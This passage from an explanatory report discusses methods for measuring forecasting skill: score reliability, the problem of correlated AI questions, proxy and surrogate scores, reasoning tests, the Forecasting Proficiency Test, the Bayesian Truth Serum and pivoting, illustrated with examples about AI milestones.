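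None of these corrections makes scores comparable across platforms. A forecaster who is one standard deviation better than average among casual users might be below average among superforecasters.

### How quickly luck averages out

If scores measure skill, people who do well on one set of questions should do well on another. The correlation between people's scores on the two sets is the reliability of the score. It would be 1 if scores depended only on skill and 0 if they depended only on luck.

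The highest figure in Atanasov and Himmelstein's review is a correlation of 0.75 between forecasters' standardised Brier scores on two random halves of their questions. It comes from 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters, who had answered an average of 43 questions each, or about 21.5 per half.

A standard formula from the theory of mental tests shows what this implies for longer and shorter records. If a record contains n questions, its reliability is n / (n + k), where k is the number of questions at which skill and luck contribute equally to the differences between people. Setting 21.5 / (21.5 + k) equal to 0.75 gives a k of about 7. The formula then predicts:

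| Resolved questions | Reliability |
|---|---|
| 7 | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0.74 |
| 43 | 0.86 |
| 65 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.93 |

After seven questions, luck accounts for about half of the differences in forecasters' scores, and it takes about 65 questions to reach a reliability of 0.9. These numbers are rough because the calculation uses the average number of questions for everyone, although half of the forecasters had answered 32 or fewer and a few had answered far more.

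The number of questions needed also depends on who is being compared. k is the ratio of luck to real differences in skill, so it rises when everyone in the group is similarly good. If the spread of skill among superforecasters were half as wide as among all volunteers, k would be four times as large, and ranking them with a reliability of 0.9 would take about 260 questions. Organisers can spot a poor forecaster much sooner than they can tell which of two excellent ones is better.

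### Why records from different seasons agree less

Reliability falls when researchers compare people across seasons instead of splitting one set of questions at random:

| Comparison | Forecasters | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Polls, seasons 2 and 3 | 412 | 0.37 |
| Polls, seasons 3 and 4 | 244 | 0.44 |
| Markets, seasons 2 and 3 | 237 | 0.25 |
| Markets, seasons 3 and 4 | 508 | 0.18 |

These figures come from Atanasov and colleagues, who compared people's rank in one season with their rank in the next. Too few questions can't be the main reason the figures are so low, because with a k of 7, two seasons in which each person answered only 20 questions should correlate at about 0.74.

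Part of the drop comes from Atanasov and colleagues excluding anyone who had reached the top 2%, which narrows the range of skill. But on a bell curve this would reduce a correlation of 0.65 only to about 0.63. Changes in people and questions over time probably matter more. Kokotajlo suggests that some volunteers may have had a child, fallen ill or started a new job, and stopped following the news for a while. Two random halves of the same record share these circumstances and are affected by the same events. A forecaster who correctly judged that a war would drag on may have scored better on several questions, with some of those questions falling in each half.

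A later IARPA tournament, the Hybrid Forecasting Competition, gave results in between. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that in its first season, the scores of 326 people recruited openly on the web had a correlation of 0.36 between two sets of 94 questions. The data included anyone who had made at least five forecasts, so some records were very short. In the second season, the correlation was 0.54 for 547 people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Item response scores were slightly less reliable than the simpler scores in both seasons, with correlations of 0.30 and 0.53.

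An organiser should therefore treat 65 questions as a minimum for finding out who forecast well in a given period, and give recent results more weight when choosing people for the next one. The record can belong to a pseudonym, provided its owner hasn't abandoned other accounts that did badly. An organiser who can't wait for 65 questions to resolve has to look for other signs of skill, such as how close people's forecasts are to the crowd's.

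### Market earnings as a sign of skill

Traders' rankings were less stable than poll rankings in both comparisons, though the difference between seasons 2 and 3 could have been chance. Atanasov and colleagues had expected this, because a single large bet can determine a trader's earnings for the season. Each trader started with $10,000 in play money, and a contract paid $100 if the event happened. A trader who spent half her money on 500 contracts at $10 each would make a profit of $45,000 if the unlikely event happened. A trader who made $200 on each of 100 questions would earn $20,000. But in a poll, the worst possible forecast on one question out of 100 adds only 0.02 to a forecaster's average Brier score.

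Yet the very best traders seemed as good as the very best poll forecasters. When newly promoted superforecasters from both systems joined the same polls in the third season, their Brier scores differed by 0.005 or less. Atanasov and colleagues conclude that markets identify elite forecasters about as well as polls do. But only 21 of these superforecasters came from markets, too few to rule out a difference of 0.01 or 0.02. All of them had also joined the elite teams, where better-informed teammates could have corrected their mistakes.

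On a real-money exchange, total profit is probably an even weaker sign of forecasting skill, since it also depends on how much money a trader started with. Some traders also make money without forecasting, by buying both sides when prices contradict each other. A market can still produce a useful track record if its operator asks traders for probabilities and scores those separately.

### When twenty AI questions count as three

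The estimate of 65 questions assumes that the outcomes are independent, which outcomes in AI often aren't. If every pair of n outcomes has a correlation of ρ, together they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent outcomes. For 20 questions with a correlation of 0.3, that is about three.

The correlation of 0.3 is only illustrative. At 0.1, the same 20 questions would be worth about seven independent ones. At 0.3, adding questions would hardly help. Even a thousand would be worth only 3.3 independent ones, because they would all depend on the same trend. With a k of 7, the Good Judgment Project's value, a record worth three independent questions has a reliability of about 0.3, compared with 0.74 for 20 independent questions.

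A run of successes on AI questions may therefore show only that a forecaster expected fast progress. Suppose again that an enthusiast gives each of 20 milestones an 80% chance of being reached on time and a sceptic gives each 20%. Even if only 15 are reached on time, the enthusiast has a far better average Brier score (0.19 against 0.49 on the ordinary scale), although neither distinguished those 15 from the other five.

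Another year of forecasts might not reveal that an AI enthusiast lacks skill. In geopolitics, the questions keep changing, so a forecaster who stays at the top for several seasons probably has some skill. In AI, the same trend may continue for years. An enthusiast would then stay near the top without learning anything new, and would drop to the bottom when progress slowed.

### Separating skill from a general lean

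The organiser needs questions whose answers don't depend much on how fast AI is progressing overall, such as which of two benchmarks will pass 90% first, which company will lead a given ranking in December, or whether a legislature will pass a particular bill. Faster progress makes both benchmarks more likely to pass 90%, but has much less bearing on which will do so first. Reversing the wording of some questions doesn't help. If the organiser asks whether a benchmark score will stay below 80%, rather than whether it will reach 80%, the enthusiast gives a probability of 20% instead of 80%, and her expectation of fast progress earns her the same score.

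Asking for quantities also helps, because an enthusiast's forecast can then be too high as well as too low. On the question "Will the score exceed 50% by the end of the year?", someone who expects a score of 95% does very well if the result is 55%, but she would do badly if the question asked for the score itself. An organiser could also combine questions about technical progress with questions about adoption, revenue and accidents. People who are bullish about everything will do worse on this mix if capabilities advance quickly but businesses adopt them slowly.

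Once both Yes and No outcomes have come in, a simple way to check whether a forecaster can tell them apart is to compare her average probability for the events that happened with her average for those that didn't. In the example of the 20 milestones, the enthusiast gave 80% to both groups, so the gap is zero. Another forecaster might have given 90% to each of the 15 that were reached and 50% to each of the five that weren't. Her average forecast is also 80%, but her gap is 40 percentage points and her Brier score is 0.07.

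The Good Judgment Project's superforecasters were better than other volunteers at distinguishing what would happen from what wouldn't. Atanasov and colleagues analysed each group's combined forecasts from the fourth season and found that this ability accounted for the superforecasters' whole advantage, as the two sets of forecasts were similarly well calibrated. An organiser who wants the same advantage on AI questions should check for this ability directly, because a good overall score doesn't guarantee it.

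### Does skill in geopolitics carry over to AI?

Organisers often avoid the problem by recruiting people who have forecast well on other questions. The superforecasters in the XPT and LEAP earned their title in geopolitics, where their views on AI could hardly have helped them. Their record is therefore good evidence of general forecasting ability, but it doesn't show how much of that ability carries over to AI.

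Atanasov and Himmelstein report evidence from *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock's 2005 book on the predictions of political experts. Experts who were well calibrated in their own speciality tended to be well calibrated outside it, with a correlation of 0.39. The correlation was 0.31 for the ability to distinguish likely from unlikely events. Both skills carried over somewhat better from short-term to long-term questions, with correlations of 0.53 and 0.44 respectively.

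These correlations understate how much skill carries over between fields, because luck affects both scores. If each score had a reliability of 0.75, a measured correlation of 0.39 would correspond to a correlation of about 0.52 between the underlying skills. Even then, forecasters' records in one field would leave most of the variation in another unexplained. The fields in Tetlock's study were also all within politics and economics, and they probably have more in common with each other than with machine learning.

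Kokotajlo is cautiously optimistic. Geopolitics covers many subjects, and people who did well on some of the project's questions tended to do well on others. He therefore thinks that their methods, such as starting from how often similar events have happened, are general ways of finding the truth. But he warns that the project's questions were mostly about events less than a year away, and that past frequencies may be less useful for advanced AI, which has few precedents. IARPA also chose questions for which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%, so success on them is little evidence that someone can tell a 1% risk of catastrophe from a 0.01% risk.

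The Arb review, by contrast, argues that it may be better to look for competent machine-learning researchers who enjoy forecasting, because forecasters need to understand machine learning to predict how a model's abilities will grow with its size and training. Its authors gave this view only 40% confidence. They also mention CSET Foretell, a forecasting tournament run by a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, where one team's relative Brier score was four times better than that of a team of "top forecasters". One of the review's authors was on the winning team, and a single tournament is weak evidence, but the result suggests that forecasters with elite records elsewhere won't necessarily do better on questions about technology.

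The choice between generalists and specialists may matter less than it seems. The review's approach would still select machine-learning researchers by how well they forecast, and an organiser could give both groups the same AI questions. If the superforecasters' skill carries over, they should soon lead on the questions that forecasters can't get right just by leaning the same way every time.

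## Can good forecasters be identified before any question resolves?

An organiser choosing forecasters for a panel on AI risk may not be able to wait for 65 questions to resolve, but she can compare the forecasts with each other from the first day. Researchers call a score intersubjective if it compares a forecaster with other forecasters instead of with the outcome.

### Scoring people against the crowd

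The simplest intersubjective score is the proxy score, which Jens Witkowski and colleagues introduced in 2017. It is a Brier score with the crowd's combined forecast in place of the outcome. Suppose five people put the chance that a new AI model will break a certain record by December at 10%, 20%, 20%, 30% and 70%. The organiser combines these forecasts, here with a plain average, to get 30%, and then squares each person's distance from it. The person who said 30% scores 0, the two who said 20% score 0.01 each, the one who said 10% scores 0.04, and the one who said 70% scores 0.16. The organiser averages each person's scores over all the questions, and a lower average is better.

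In a group this small, every forecast pulls the average noticeably towards itself. Without the 70% forecast, the average of the other four would be 20%, and the person who said 70% would score 0.25. Small panels should therefore compare each member with the average of the others. The organiser can also replace the plain average with a better combined forecast. In their analysis of the Good Judgment Project, Atanasov and Himmelstein used only the most recent 72% of forecasts on each question, gave more weight to people who updated often, and moved the result further from 50%.

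A variant, the expected Brier score, is the score a forecaster should expect if the crowd's probability is right. If the crowd's probability is c and hers is q, her expected score is (q − c)² + c(1 − c). The first term is her proxy score, and the second is the same for everyone who answers the question. The two scores therefore rank forecasters in the same order if they all answered the same questions.

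Proxy scores rank people by their true accuracy if the crowd is unbiased, meaning that its errors average zero over many questions and are unrelated to the errors of the person being scored. If an event's true probability is p and a person forecasts q, her expected Brier score is (q − p)² plus p(1 − p), and her expected proxy score is (q − p)² plus the variance of the crowd's error. Only (q − p)² depends on her forecast, so the people closest to p should get the best scores under both methods. But if the crowd's forecasts are 10 percentage points too low on average, people whose forecasts are also 10 points too low will get the best proxy scores.

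### Similarity scores and surrogate scores

Similarity scores are cruder. The organiser counts forecasts above 50% as Yes and those below 50% as No, then calculates how often each person agrees with the others. In the example of the five forecasters, the four who gave 30% or less each agree with three of the four others and score 75%, while the person who said 70% scores 0%. Atanasov and Himmelstein cite studies in which people's similarity scores had rank correlations of 0.56 to 0.84 with their accuracy on the same questions. But the method ignores how far each forecast is from 50%, so if everyone on a panel puts the risk of an AI catastrophe below 50%, they all receive a perfect score on that question, whether they said 0.01% or 40%.

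Surrogate scores are more ambitious, because they try to remove the effect of errors in whatever replaces the outcome. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, begin with a yes-or-no stand-in whose error rates the organiser knows. Suppose the stand-in is No for 20% of the events that happen, and Yes for 10% of the events that don't. A forecaster says 80%, so her Brier score would be 0.04 if the event happened and 0.64 if it didn't. The organiser needs one score to award when the stand-in is Yes and another to award when it is No, chosen so that they average out to the right Brier score in both cases:

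- If the event happened: 0.8 × (Yes score) + 0.2 × (No score) = 0.04
- If it did not: 0.1 × (Yes score) + 0.9 × (No score) = 0.64

The solution is −0.13 for Yes and 0.73 for No. Although −0.13 is lower than a perfect Brier score of 0, over many questions these scores average out to what the real outcomes would have given. The correction is impossible if the two error rates add up to 1. For example, a stand-in that misses 60% of the events that happen and wrongly reports 40% of those that don't will be Yes 40% of the time whether or not the event happens, so it gives no information about the outcome.

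The organiser usually doesn't know the error rates, but Liu and Chen show how to estimate them by giving each question to three people and looking at how their answers agree across many questions. The organiser also has to know whether most of the events happen. Otherwise, the same answers could come from people who are usually right about rare events or usually wrong about common ones. On data from a large forecasting competition, the resulting surrogate scores came close to the participants' true Brier scores. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that in a later comparison across 14 datasets, surrogate scores matched accuracy slightly better than proxy scores did.

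Surrogate scoring assumes that forecasters make mistakes independently and have the same error rates on every question. Forecasters who have all read the same misleading article break the first assumption. Surrogate scores can correct for frequent careless mistakes, but they can't detect a mistake that everyone shares.

### Why a crowd can be a better yardstick than an outcome

Scoring forecasters against a crowd's forecast can identify the better one more reliably than scoring them against the outcome, because a single outcome is weak evidence of who made the better forecast. Suppose an event's true probability is 30%, and one forecaster says 30% while another says 60%. The event will happen 30% of the time, and the worse forecaster will then get the better Brier score (0.16 against 0.49). A proxy score, which uses the crowd's forecast in place of the outcome, favors the better forecaster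 whenever the crowd's forecast is below 45%, the midpoint between the two. The crowd can therefore overestimate the probability by almost 15 percentage points and still rank the two correctly.

The outcome is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of the event's probability. If the probability is 30%, the outcome, recorded as 1 or 0, has a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. If the crowd is typically wrong by 10 points in either direction, its variance is only 0.01. The organiser would need about 21 outcomes to reduce the noise to the level of one crowd forecast. In practice, scoring forecasters against the crowd can't shorten a test by that much, because they do better on some questions than on others whether she scores them against the crowd or against outcomes.

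*Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* presents a simulation of when forecasters can be judged more reliably against the crowd than against the outcomes. It then reports a study in which 894 people made forecasts and metapredictions, which are predictions of what other people will forecast. Intersubjective measures, which score people against the crowd, captured forecasting ability more efficiently than scores against the outcomes, and these included measures that used the metapredictions. A metaprediction can reveal skill because someone who can work out what a well-informed crowd will say must know much of what the crowd knows.

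The advantage of proxy scores should shrink as more questions resolve, because luck averages out over many outcomes while any bias in the crowd's forecasts remains. An organiser with five resolved questions may learn more from proxy scores, but one with a hundred should rely mainly on the outcomes.

### How well proxy scores find accurate people

Witkowski and colleagues tested proxy scores on data from the Good Judgment Project. They calculated forecasters' proxy scores on 30 questions, then compared the accuracy of pairs of forecasters on a separate set of questions. The forecaster with the better proxy score was more accurate in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. If scores follow a bell curve, 65% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.45. Actual track records are also far from perfect predictors. The correlation between two halves of a Good Judgment Project record is about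 0.75, which would correspond to picking the better forecaster in about 77% of pairs.

*The Wisdom of Many in Few* (Himmelstein, Budescu and Ho, 2023) reports an experiment in which 175 forecasters answered the same 11 questions about politics, economics and public health on the same five occasions, three weeks apart, so that their scores would be comparable. The forecasters' proxy scores had a correlation of 0.66 with their Brier scores on the same questions.

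This figure is inflated because the same forecasts went into both scores. If someone gave 90% to an event that the crowd put at 10%, and it didn't happen, that one mistake worsened both their proxy score and their Brier score. Himmelstein and colleagues therefore divided the 11 questions into a group of five and a group of six in all 462 possible ways, and compared people's proxy scores in one group with their Brier scores in the other. The average correlation fell to 0.44, which is still useful given that the proxy scores used only five or six questions and no outcomes. They also found that small groups of forecasters chosen by these scores, and sometimes even single forecasters, were nearly as accurate as much larger crowds. But the scores were slightly better at identifying poor forecasters than the best ones.

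The most useful comparison is Atanasov and Himmelstein's own analysis of 515 Good Judgment Project forecasters, because it tests many signals on the same people. They randomly split each person's questions in half, measured the signals in one half, and compared them with accuracy in the other. They measured test scores, education and similar traits only once. In the table, a positive number means that higher values of a signal went with greater accuracy.

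| Signal | Correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on the other half of the questions | 0.74 |
| Closeness to the crowd, all forecasts | 0.60 |
| Closeness to the crowd, first forecasts only | 0.52 |
| Small updates | 0.45 |
| Frequent updates | 0.32 |
| Reasoning tests | 0.27 |
| Extreme first forecasts | 0.15 |
| Political knowledge | 0.10 |
| Self-reported open-mindedness | 0.10 |
| Advanced degree | −0.01 |
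| Self-rated expertise | 0.00 |

Proxy scores were the best signal of forecasting skill that didn't depend on knowing outcomes. They worked almost as well when based only on each person's first forecast on a question, which an organiser can score as soon as a few other people have answered.

These forecasters were competing on accuracy, so they had no reason to imitate the crowd. The correlations would probably fall if they knew the organiser was selecting people for closeness to the crowd, since copying a published consensus takes no skill.

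### When the crowd is wrong about AI

Proxy scores work badly when a minority has noticed something the crowd has missed. Suppose the crowd gives an AI system a 5% chance of reaching some milestone by the end of next year. One forecaster says 6% and another says 30%, and the system reaches the milestone.

| Forecast | Proxy score (crowd at 5%) | Brier score (event happened) |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.0001 | 0.88 |
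| 30% | 0.0625 | 0.49 |

The first forecaster has the better proxy score, and the second has the better Brier score. One such case doesn't prove that the crowd was biased. But suppose the organiser asks 20 questions like this, with the same three forecasts on each, and six of the milestones are reached. The second forecaster, who said 30% each time, was right about how often they would be reached, and has an average Brier score of 0.21 against the first's 0.27. The second forecaster's average proxy score is still the worse one, at 0.0625 against 0.0001, so asking more questions like this would make the organiser more confident in the wrong ranking.

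This is a particular danger with AI, where a crowd that underestimates the speed of progress will give probabilities that are too low on many questions at once. A large majority doesn't prove much either. Atanasov and Himmelstein imagine 19 forecasters who give identical answers because they share the same information, and a twentieth, equally skilled, whose different information leads to a different answer. The twentieth forecast may be the most valuable, but it gets the worst proxy score. A contribution score, which measures how much the crowd's accuracy falls without a given person's forecast, would reveal that value, but it can't be calculated until the questions resolve.

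Atanasov and Himmelstein suggest scoring people against a more accurate group, such as superforecasters. This helps only if that group is less biased on the subject. On extinction caused by AI, the organiser's choice of group would settle the dispute she recruited the panel to examine. Scoring people against the XPT's experts, whose median forecast was 3%, would favour worried forecasters, while scoring them against its superforecasters, whose median was 0.38%, would favour sceptics.

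Proxy scores based on squared distances also share the Brier score's weakness with small probabilities. If the crowd's forecast is 3%, a forecaster who says 0.38% scores 0.0007 and one who says 10% scores 0.0049. The second penalty is seven times larger, although the first forecast is about an eighth of the crowd's and the second is only about three times the crowd's. A proxy score based on the logarithmic rule would penalize the two forecasts almost equally.

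An organiser can partly guard against a biased crowd by checking its forecasts on AI questions that have already resolved. If they were too low much more often than too high, she should not treat closeness to that crowd as a sign of skill on similar questions. She cannot make this check for questions about 2100.

### What forecasters do and write

An organiser can look for signs of skill in a forecaster's behaviour without comparing them to the crowd, even if the forecaster is pseudonymous. The strongest behavioural signal in the table is the size of people's updates. Accurate forecasters tend to change their forecasts in small steps, for instance from 20% to 24%, while inaccurate ones tend to make large changes. When Atanasov asked 30 Twitter users which of four traits was most closely related to accuracy, fewer than 20% chose the size of updates, while 40% chose open-mindedness.

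The size of a forecaster's updates gives partly the same information as the proxy score. Forecasters who made larger updates also tended to be further from the crowd (a correlation of 0.66), since someone whose first forecast is reasonable rarely needs to move far. Update frequency adds more new information and is very stable, with a correlation of 0.98 between the two halves of people's questions. Re-entering the same forecast had almost no relation to accuracy, and the forecasters who attempted the most questions were somewhat less accurate.

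When Atanasov and Himmelstein combined all the signals that don't need outcomes in one statistical model, closeness to the crowd contributed most, followed by how extreme a person's first forecasts were. The second result is surprising because extremeness on its own was only weakly related to accuracy. But among people equally close to the crowd, those with more extreme forecasts were more likely to be good forecasters. If the crowd was at 20%, for example, someone at 15% was more likely to be good than someone at 25%. This may be because the crowd's combined forecast was still too cautious, in which case a better way of combining forecasts would remove the advantage.

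All these signals take time to appear, and they are only correlated with accuracy. A poor forecaster who starts making many small updates will look more skilled, even though their forecasts are no more accurate.

Forecasters' written reasons can be examined before any question resolves. Atanasov and Himmelstein review studies in which accurate forecasters wrote more, cited more sources and weighed opposing considerations. The best sign was mention of a comparison class, a set of similar past cases, such as how often AI companies have met their announced release dates. Its correlation with accuracy was 0.18 in one study and 0.32 in another. Accuracy was also higher among people who wrote more about the past and lower among those who wrote more about the future. In a study of Good Judgment Open, strong positive or negative feeling in the text went with lower accuracy. Expressions of uncertainty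 went with higher accuracy on that platform but with lower accuracy in statements about company earnings, so a rule learned from one kind of text may fail on another. This research also predates language models that can write a balanced, well-sourced explanation on request, so these signs may be less reliable now.

#### Contradictions and unanswerable questions

An organiser can also test whether a person's probabilities are coherent, meaning that they obey the rules of probability. The XPT participants who thought an event more likely by 2030 than by 2050 would fail, as would anyone whose probabilities for the possible winners of a race didn't add up to 100%. Among 75 forecasters tested on 11 questions, scores on an 18-item coherence test had a correlation of 0.50 with accuracy, and scores on a 9-item version had a correlation of 0.39. Both correlations are high for a test that can be scored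 immediately. But a coherence test can only expose bad forecasts. Someone who gives every AI milestone a 1% chance by 2030 and a 2% chance by 2050 would pass, however inaccurate those probabilities were.

Another method is to include questions that have no correct answer, such as one about the score of a model that doesn't exist, and see who declines to answer. Atanasov and Himmelstein report that Bennett and Steyvers found a correlation of 0.46 between skipping such questions and accuracy. But Merkle, Petrov and colleagues later included a score from this kind of task among the 20 test scores in *Identifying good forecasters via adaptive cognitive tests* (2024), and found that it gave little information about people at any level of ability.

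### Credentials, confidence and reasoning tests

Organisers often choose experts by their credentials and reputation, which are poor guides to forecasting skill. In the table, an advanced degree made no difference, although the Good Judgment Project required a bachelor's degree, so the comparison doesn't cover people with less education. In medicine, one study found no correlation between scientists' forecasting accuracy and their h-index, a measure of how much other researchers cite them, while another found a weak correlation of 0.15. Tetlock's earlier study of political experts found that the more governments and journalists consulted an expert, the more overconfident that expert tended to be, with a correlation of 0.33.

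Even knowledge of the exact subject may not improve forecasts. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, scientists' Brier scores were slightly worse on the studies closest to their expertise (0.61) than on others (0.52), though the difference could have been due to chance. In the XPT, experts and superforecasters did about equally well on the 38 near-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Experts may still be needed to supply the facts and arguments that the other panelists use.

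People's ratings of their own expertise are no better. Good Judgment Project volunteers rated their expertise on each question from 1 to 5, and those ratings had a correlation of 0.00 with accuracy. The ratings did reliably measure how expert people felt, since their ratings on one half of their questions had a correlation of 0.97 with their ratings on the other half.

Reasoning tests predict accuracy better. *Forecasting forecaster accuracy* (Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu, 2021) found that intelligence measured before a tournament consistently predicted accuracy in it. The usual tests ask people to complete a series of numbers or shapes, solve problems about risk, or answer questions whose obvious answer is wrong. Most correlations with accuracy in Atanasov and Himmelstein's review are between 0.15 and 0.30. Two free tests predicted accuracy as well as a set that also included two commercial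 ones.

Reasoning tests are mainly useful to an organiser before people have made any forecasts. In the combined model, reasoning scores added almost nothing once the model included how close people's forecasts were to the crowd's and how people updated them.

### The Forecasting Proficiency Test

Tests designed specifically for forecasting have correlated much more strongly with accuracy. Merkle and colleagues gave 1,194 people a set of short tests and asked them to forecast 36 quantities in economics, politics and entertainment. The correlation between test performance and forecasting accuracy was 0.67, so the tests accounted for about 45% of the variation in accuracy. In a pilot with 170 people recruited on Facebook, the correlation was 0.71.

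These figures may be higher than the Good Judgment Project's partly because that project's volunteers were educated people who had chosen to spend months forecasting. If everyone in a group reasons well, differences in reasoning can't explain much of the variation in their accuracy. The figures may also be higher because the forecasting questions asked people to continue a series of numbers, which is similar to what some of the tests involved.

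One of the most informative tasks takes two or three minutes and measures denominator neglect, the tendency to treat 8 chances in 100 as better than 1 in 10 because 8 is more than 1. Scores on this task alone correlated with forecasting accuracy at more than 0.5. In the pilot, a selection of tests that took about 17 minutes in total had a correlation of 0.61, compared with 0.70 for a simple average of the full set, which took about 103 minutes.

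Merkle and colleagues also tried an adaptive version, which chose each person's next test based on their results so far. It gave nearly everyone the tests in a similar order, so an organiser would lose little by using one fixed list.

The data came from the project that produced *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, a one-hour assessment that combines cognitive tasks with real forecasting questions. The test explains 75% of the variance in people's accuracy on a wide variety of events, a correlation of about 0.87. Skill at using base rates (how often something happens in general) and skill at correctly revising a probability in light of new evidence each predicted accuracy, even after controlling for general intelligence. Each forecasting question asks for five quantiles of a future quantity (Setti, Feuerstahler and colleagues, *Measuring Forecasting Proficiency*). An organiser who scores those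 answers against outcomes has to wait for the questions to resolve. If she needs a result the same day, she can use only the cognitive tasks, and Merkle and colleagues' figure of 45% is a better guide than 75% to how well those tasks predict accuracy.

The top 20% of people who took the Forecasting Proficiency Test forecast about as accurately as established superforecasters. This suggests that many capable forecasters have never entered a tournament, although superforecasters may also do less well without their teams. Two-thirds of the superforecasters scored above the 75th percentile, so an organiser who admitted only the top quarter would have turned away the other third.

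The cognitive tasks are better at identifying weak forecasters than elite ones. Merkle and colleagues calculated how much each task reveals about people at different levels of ability, and found that most reveal more about people who are below average. Someone who thinks 8 in 100 is a better chance than 1 in 10 will probably forecast badly, but many people who avoid that mistake are not exceptional forecasters. The scoring made this worse by treating the highest score anyone had achieved on a task as the maximum, so it couldn't register a later participant who did better. An organiser can use the tasks to decide whom to leave out, but needs other evidence to choose among the rest.

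The test's forecasting questions also have to resolve fairly soon to be useful, and Merkle and colleagues chose questions that anyone could understand. A high score is therefore weaker evidence about someone's forecasts of AI in 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* leaves open how short-run accuracy relates to medium-run accuracy. The institute hopes to study this when the XPT's questions about 2030 resolve.

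## What can be learned by asking people what others will answer?

An organiser can use metapredictions to correct the panel's answer as well as to find its skilled members, because someone with uncommon knowledge often realises that most people lack it. When asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, most people say yes because it is a large, famous city in the state. The few who know that the capital is Harrisburg also expect most people to get the question wrong, but a vote counts only their answers.

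### Choosing the surprisingly popular answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than people predicted. Suppose an organiser asks a panel whether an AI system will reach some milestone by December, and also what share of the panel will say yes. If 40% say yes and the average prediction was 25%, yes is "surprisingly popular", so the organiser chooses it even though 60% said no.

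To see the reasoning behind the rule, suppose that 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and that 60% say yes given that it isn't. People know roughly how common each answer would be in either case, but not which case is true, so their predictions of the yes share fall between 60% and 90%. The actual share is 60%, below the average prediction, so "no" is surprisingly popular.

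Weighting votes by confidence can't replace this comparison. Prelec and colleagues show why with two invented panels whose members reason perfectly from what they know. In the first, 95% would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital of Pennsylvania and 67% would if it weren't. In the second, which considers whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, 67% would say yes if it were and 17% would if it weren't. The predicted shares in the table follow from these assumptions.

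| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Average confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the share who say yes | 81% | 42% |
| Correct answer | No | Yes |

The votes and confidence levels are the same for both questions, so no formula that uses only these could get both right. People's predictions of what others will answer differ between the two questions.

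Nobody on a forecasting panel can know the answer yet, so Prelec and colleagues suggest asking whether an outcome is more likely than not, given current evidence. A surprisingly popular yes then means only that the panel's evidence favours yes, and the probability could be 55% or 95%.

### The Bayesian Truth Serum

People may have reasons to misreport. Someone who wants yes to win could predict that hardly anyone will say it, which makes yes look more surprising. Dražen Prelec's Bayesian Truth Serum, which he published in 2004, discourages this by paying for both answers. A respondent who gives answer k receives the score

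ln(x̄ₖ / ȳₖ) + α Σⱼ x̄ⱼ ln(yⱼ / x̄ⱼ)

where

- x̄ₖ is the share of respondents who gave answer k;
- ȳₖ is the geometric mean of everyone's predictions of that share;
- yⱼ is her own prediction of the share who would give answer j, and the sum covers every possible answer;
- α is a positive number that sets how much predictions count.

The first term is the information score. It is positive if her answer was more common than people predicted. The second is the prediction score, which reaches its maximum of 0 when she predicts every share exactly.

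Suppose, in the milestone example, that everyone predicted 25% would say yes, and 40% did. Each respondent who said yes gets an information score of ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, and each who said no gets ln(0.60/0.75) = −0.22. Everyone's prediction score is −0.05. If α is 1, the panel's scores add up to zero, so the organiser only moves money from some respondents to others.

The information score rewards honesty even though respondents don't know which answer will be surprisingly common, because each person's own opinion is evidence about what others think. McCoy and Prelec (2017), in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions*, point to the false-consensus effect: people who hold an opinion expect it to be more common than other people do. It is reasonable for someone to count herself as a sample of one, though psychologists often treat this effect as a bias.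 She should therefore expect her own opinion to be more common than people predict on average.

In the invented Philadelphia panel, someone who believes the answer is yes can expect an information score of 0.01 for saying yes and −0.55 for saying no. Someone who believes the answer is no can expect 0.32 for saying no and −0.14 for saying yes. Both can expect a higher score if they answer honestly, as long as the others do too.

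This result depends on strong assumptions. Respondents must share a common prior, meaning they would hold the same beliefs if they had the same information, although the organiser doesn't have to know it. Their private information must be independent once the true answer is fixed, and there must be enough of them that one person's answer hardly changes the shares.

### From votes to probabilities

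A vote counts a forecast of 51% the same as one of 99%. In *Extracting the Wisdom of Crowds When Information Is Shared* (2019), Palley and Soll asked people for their own estimate and for what they expected everyone else's average to be. They used the difference to correct the panel's average, a method they call pivoting.

Suppose every member of a large panel has read the same public evidence, which points to a probability of 20%. Each has also done some private research, and these findings vary but average 60%. If everyone weights the public evidence and their own research equally, the mean forecast is 40%. The public evidence gets half the weight in that mean, though it is only one piece of evidence, however many people have read it. If the panel has enough independent findings, the best estimate is close to 60%.

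Each member also predicts the others' average forecast. Her own forecast is her best guess at what their research shows, and she expects them to give that research and the public 20% equal weight. She therefore predicts a number halfway between 20% and her own forecast, and the mean of these metapredictions is 30%.

The organiser sees only the 40% and the 30%. The gap suggests that private evidence is pulling forecasts up, so she moves the average further in that direction. In the minimal version of pivoting, she adds the gap once:

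mean forecast + (mean forecast − mean metaprediction) = 40% + 10% = 50%

The ideal correction is larger. The organiser should divide the gap by p × w, where p is the share of the panel with private evidence and w is the weight they give it. Here p is 1 and w is 0.5, so the corrected forecast is 40% + 10%/0.5 = 60%. In practice she doesn't know these numbers, and a bad guess can badly distort the forecast. If she guessed that p × w was 0.1, her forecast would be 140%. Minimal pivoting avoids this by making the smallest correction that the formula allows.

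Rilling (2024), in *Neutral Pivoting*, argues for adding the gap twice, which gives 60% in the example. He proves that, for large panels that fit Palley and Soll's model, this is the largest multiple that never has a higher expected squared error than the plain average. If every value of p and w between 0 and 1 is equally likely, adding the gap twice beats adding it once 94% of the time, and is still too cautious 85% of the time. But those values may not be equally likely, and minimal pivoting would be better on a panel where almost everyone has strong private evidence.

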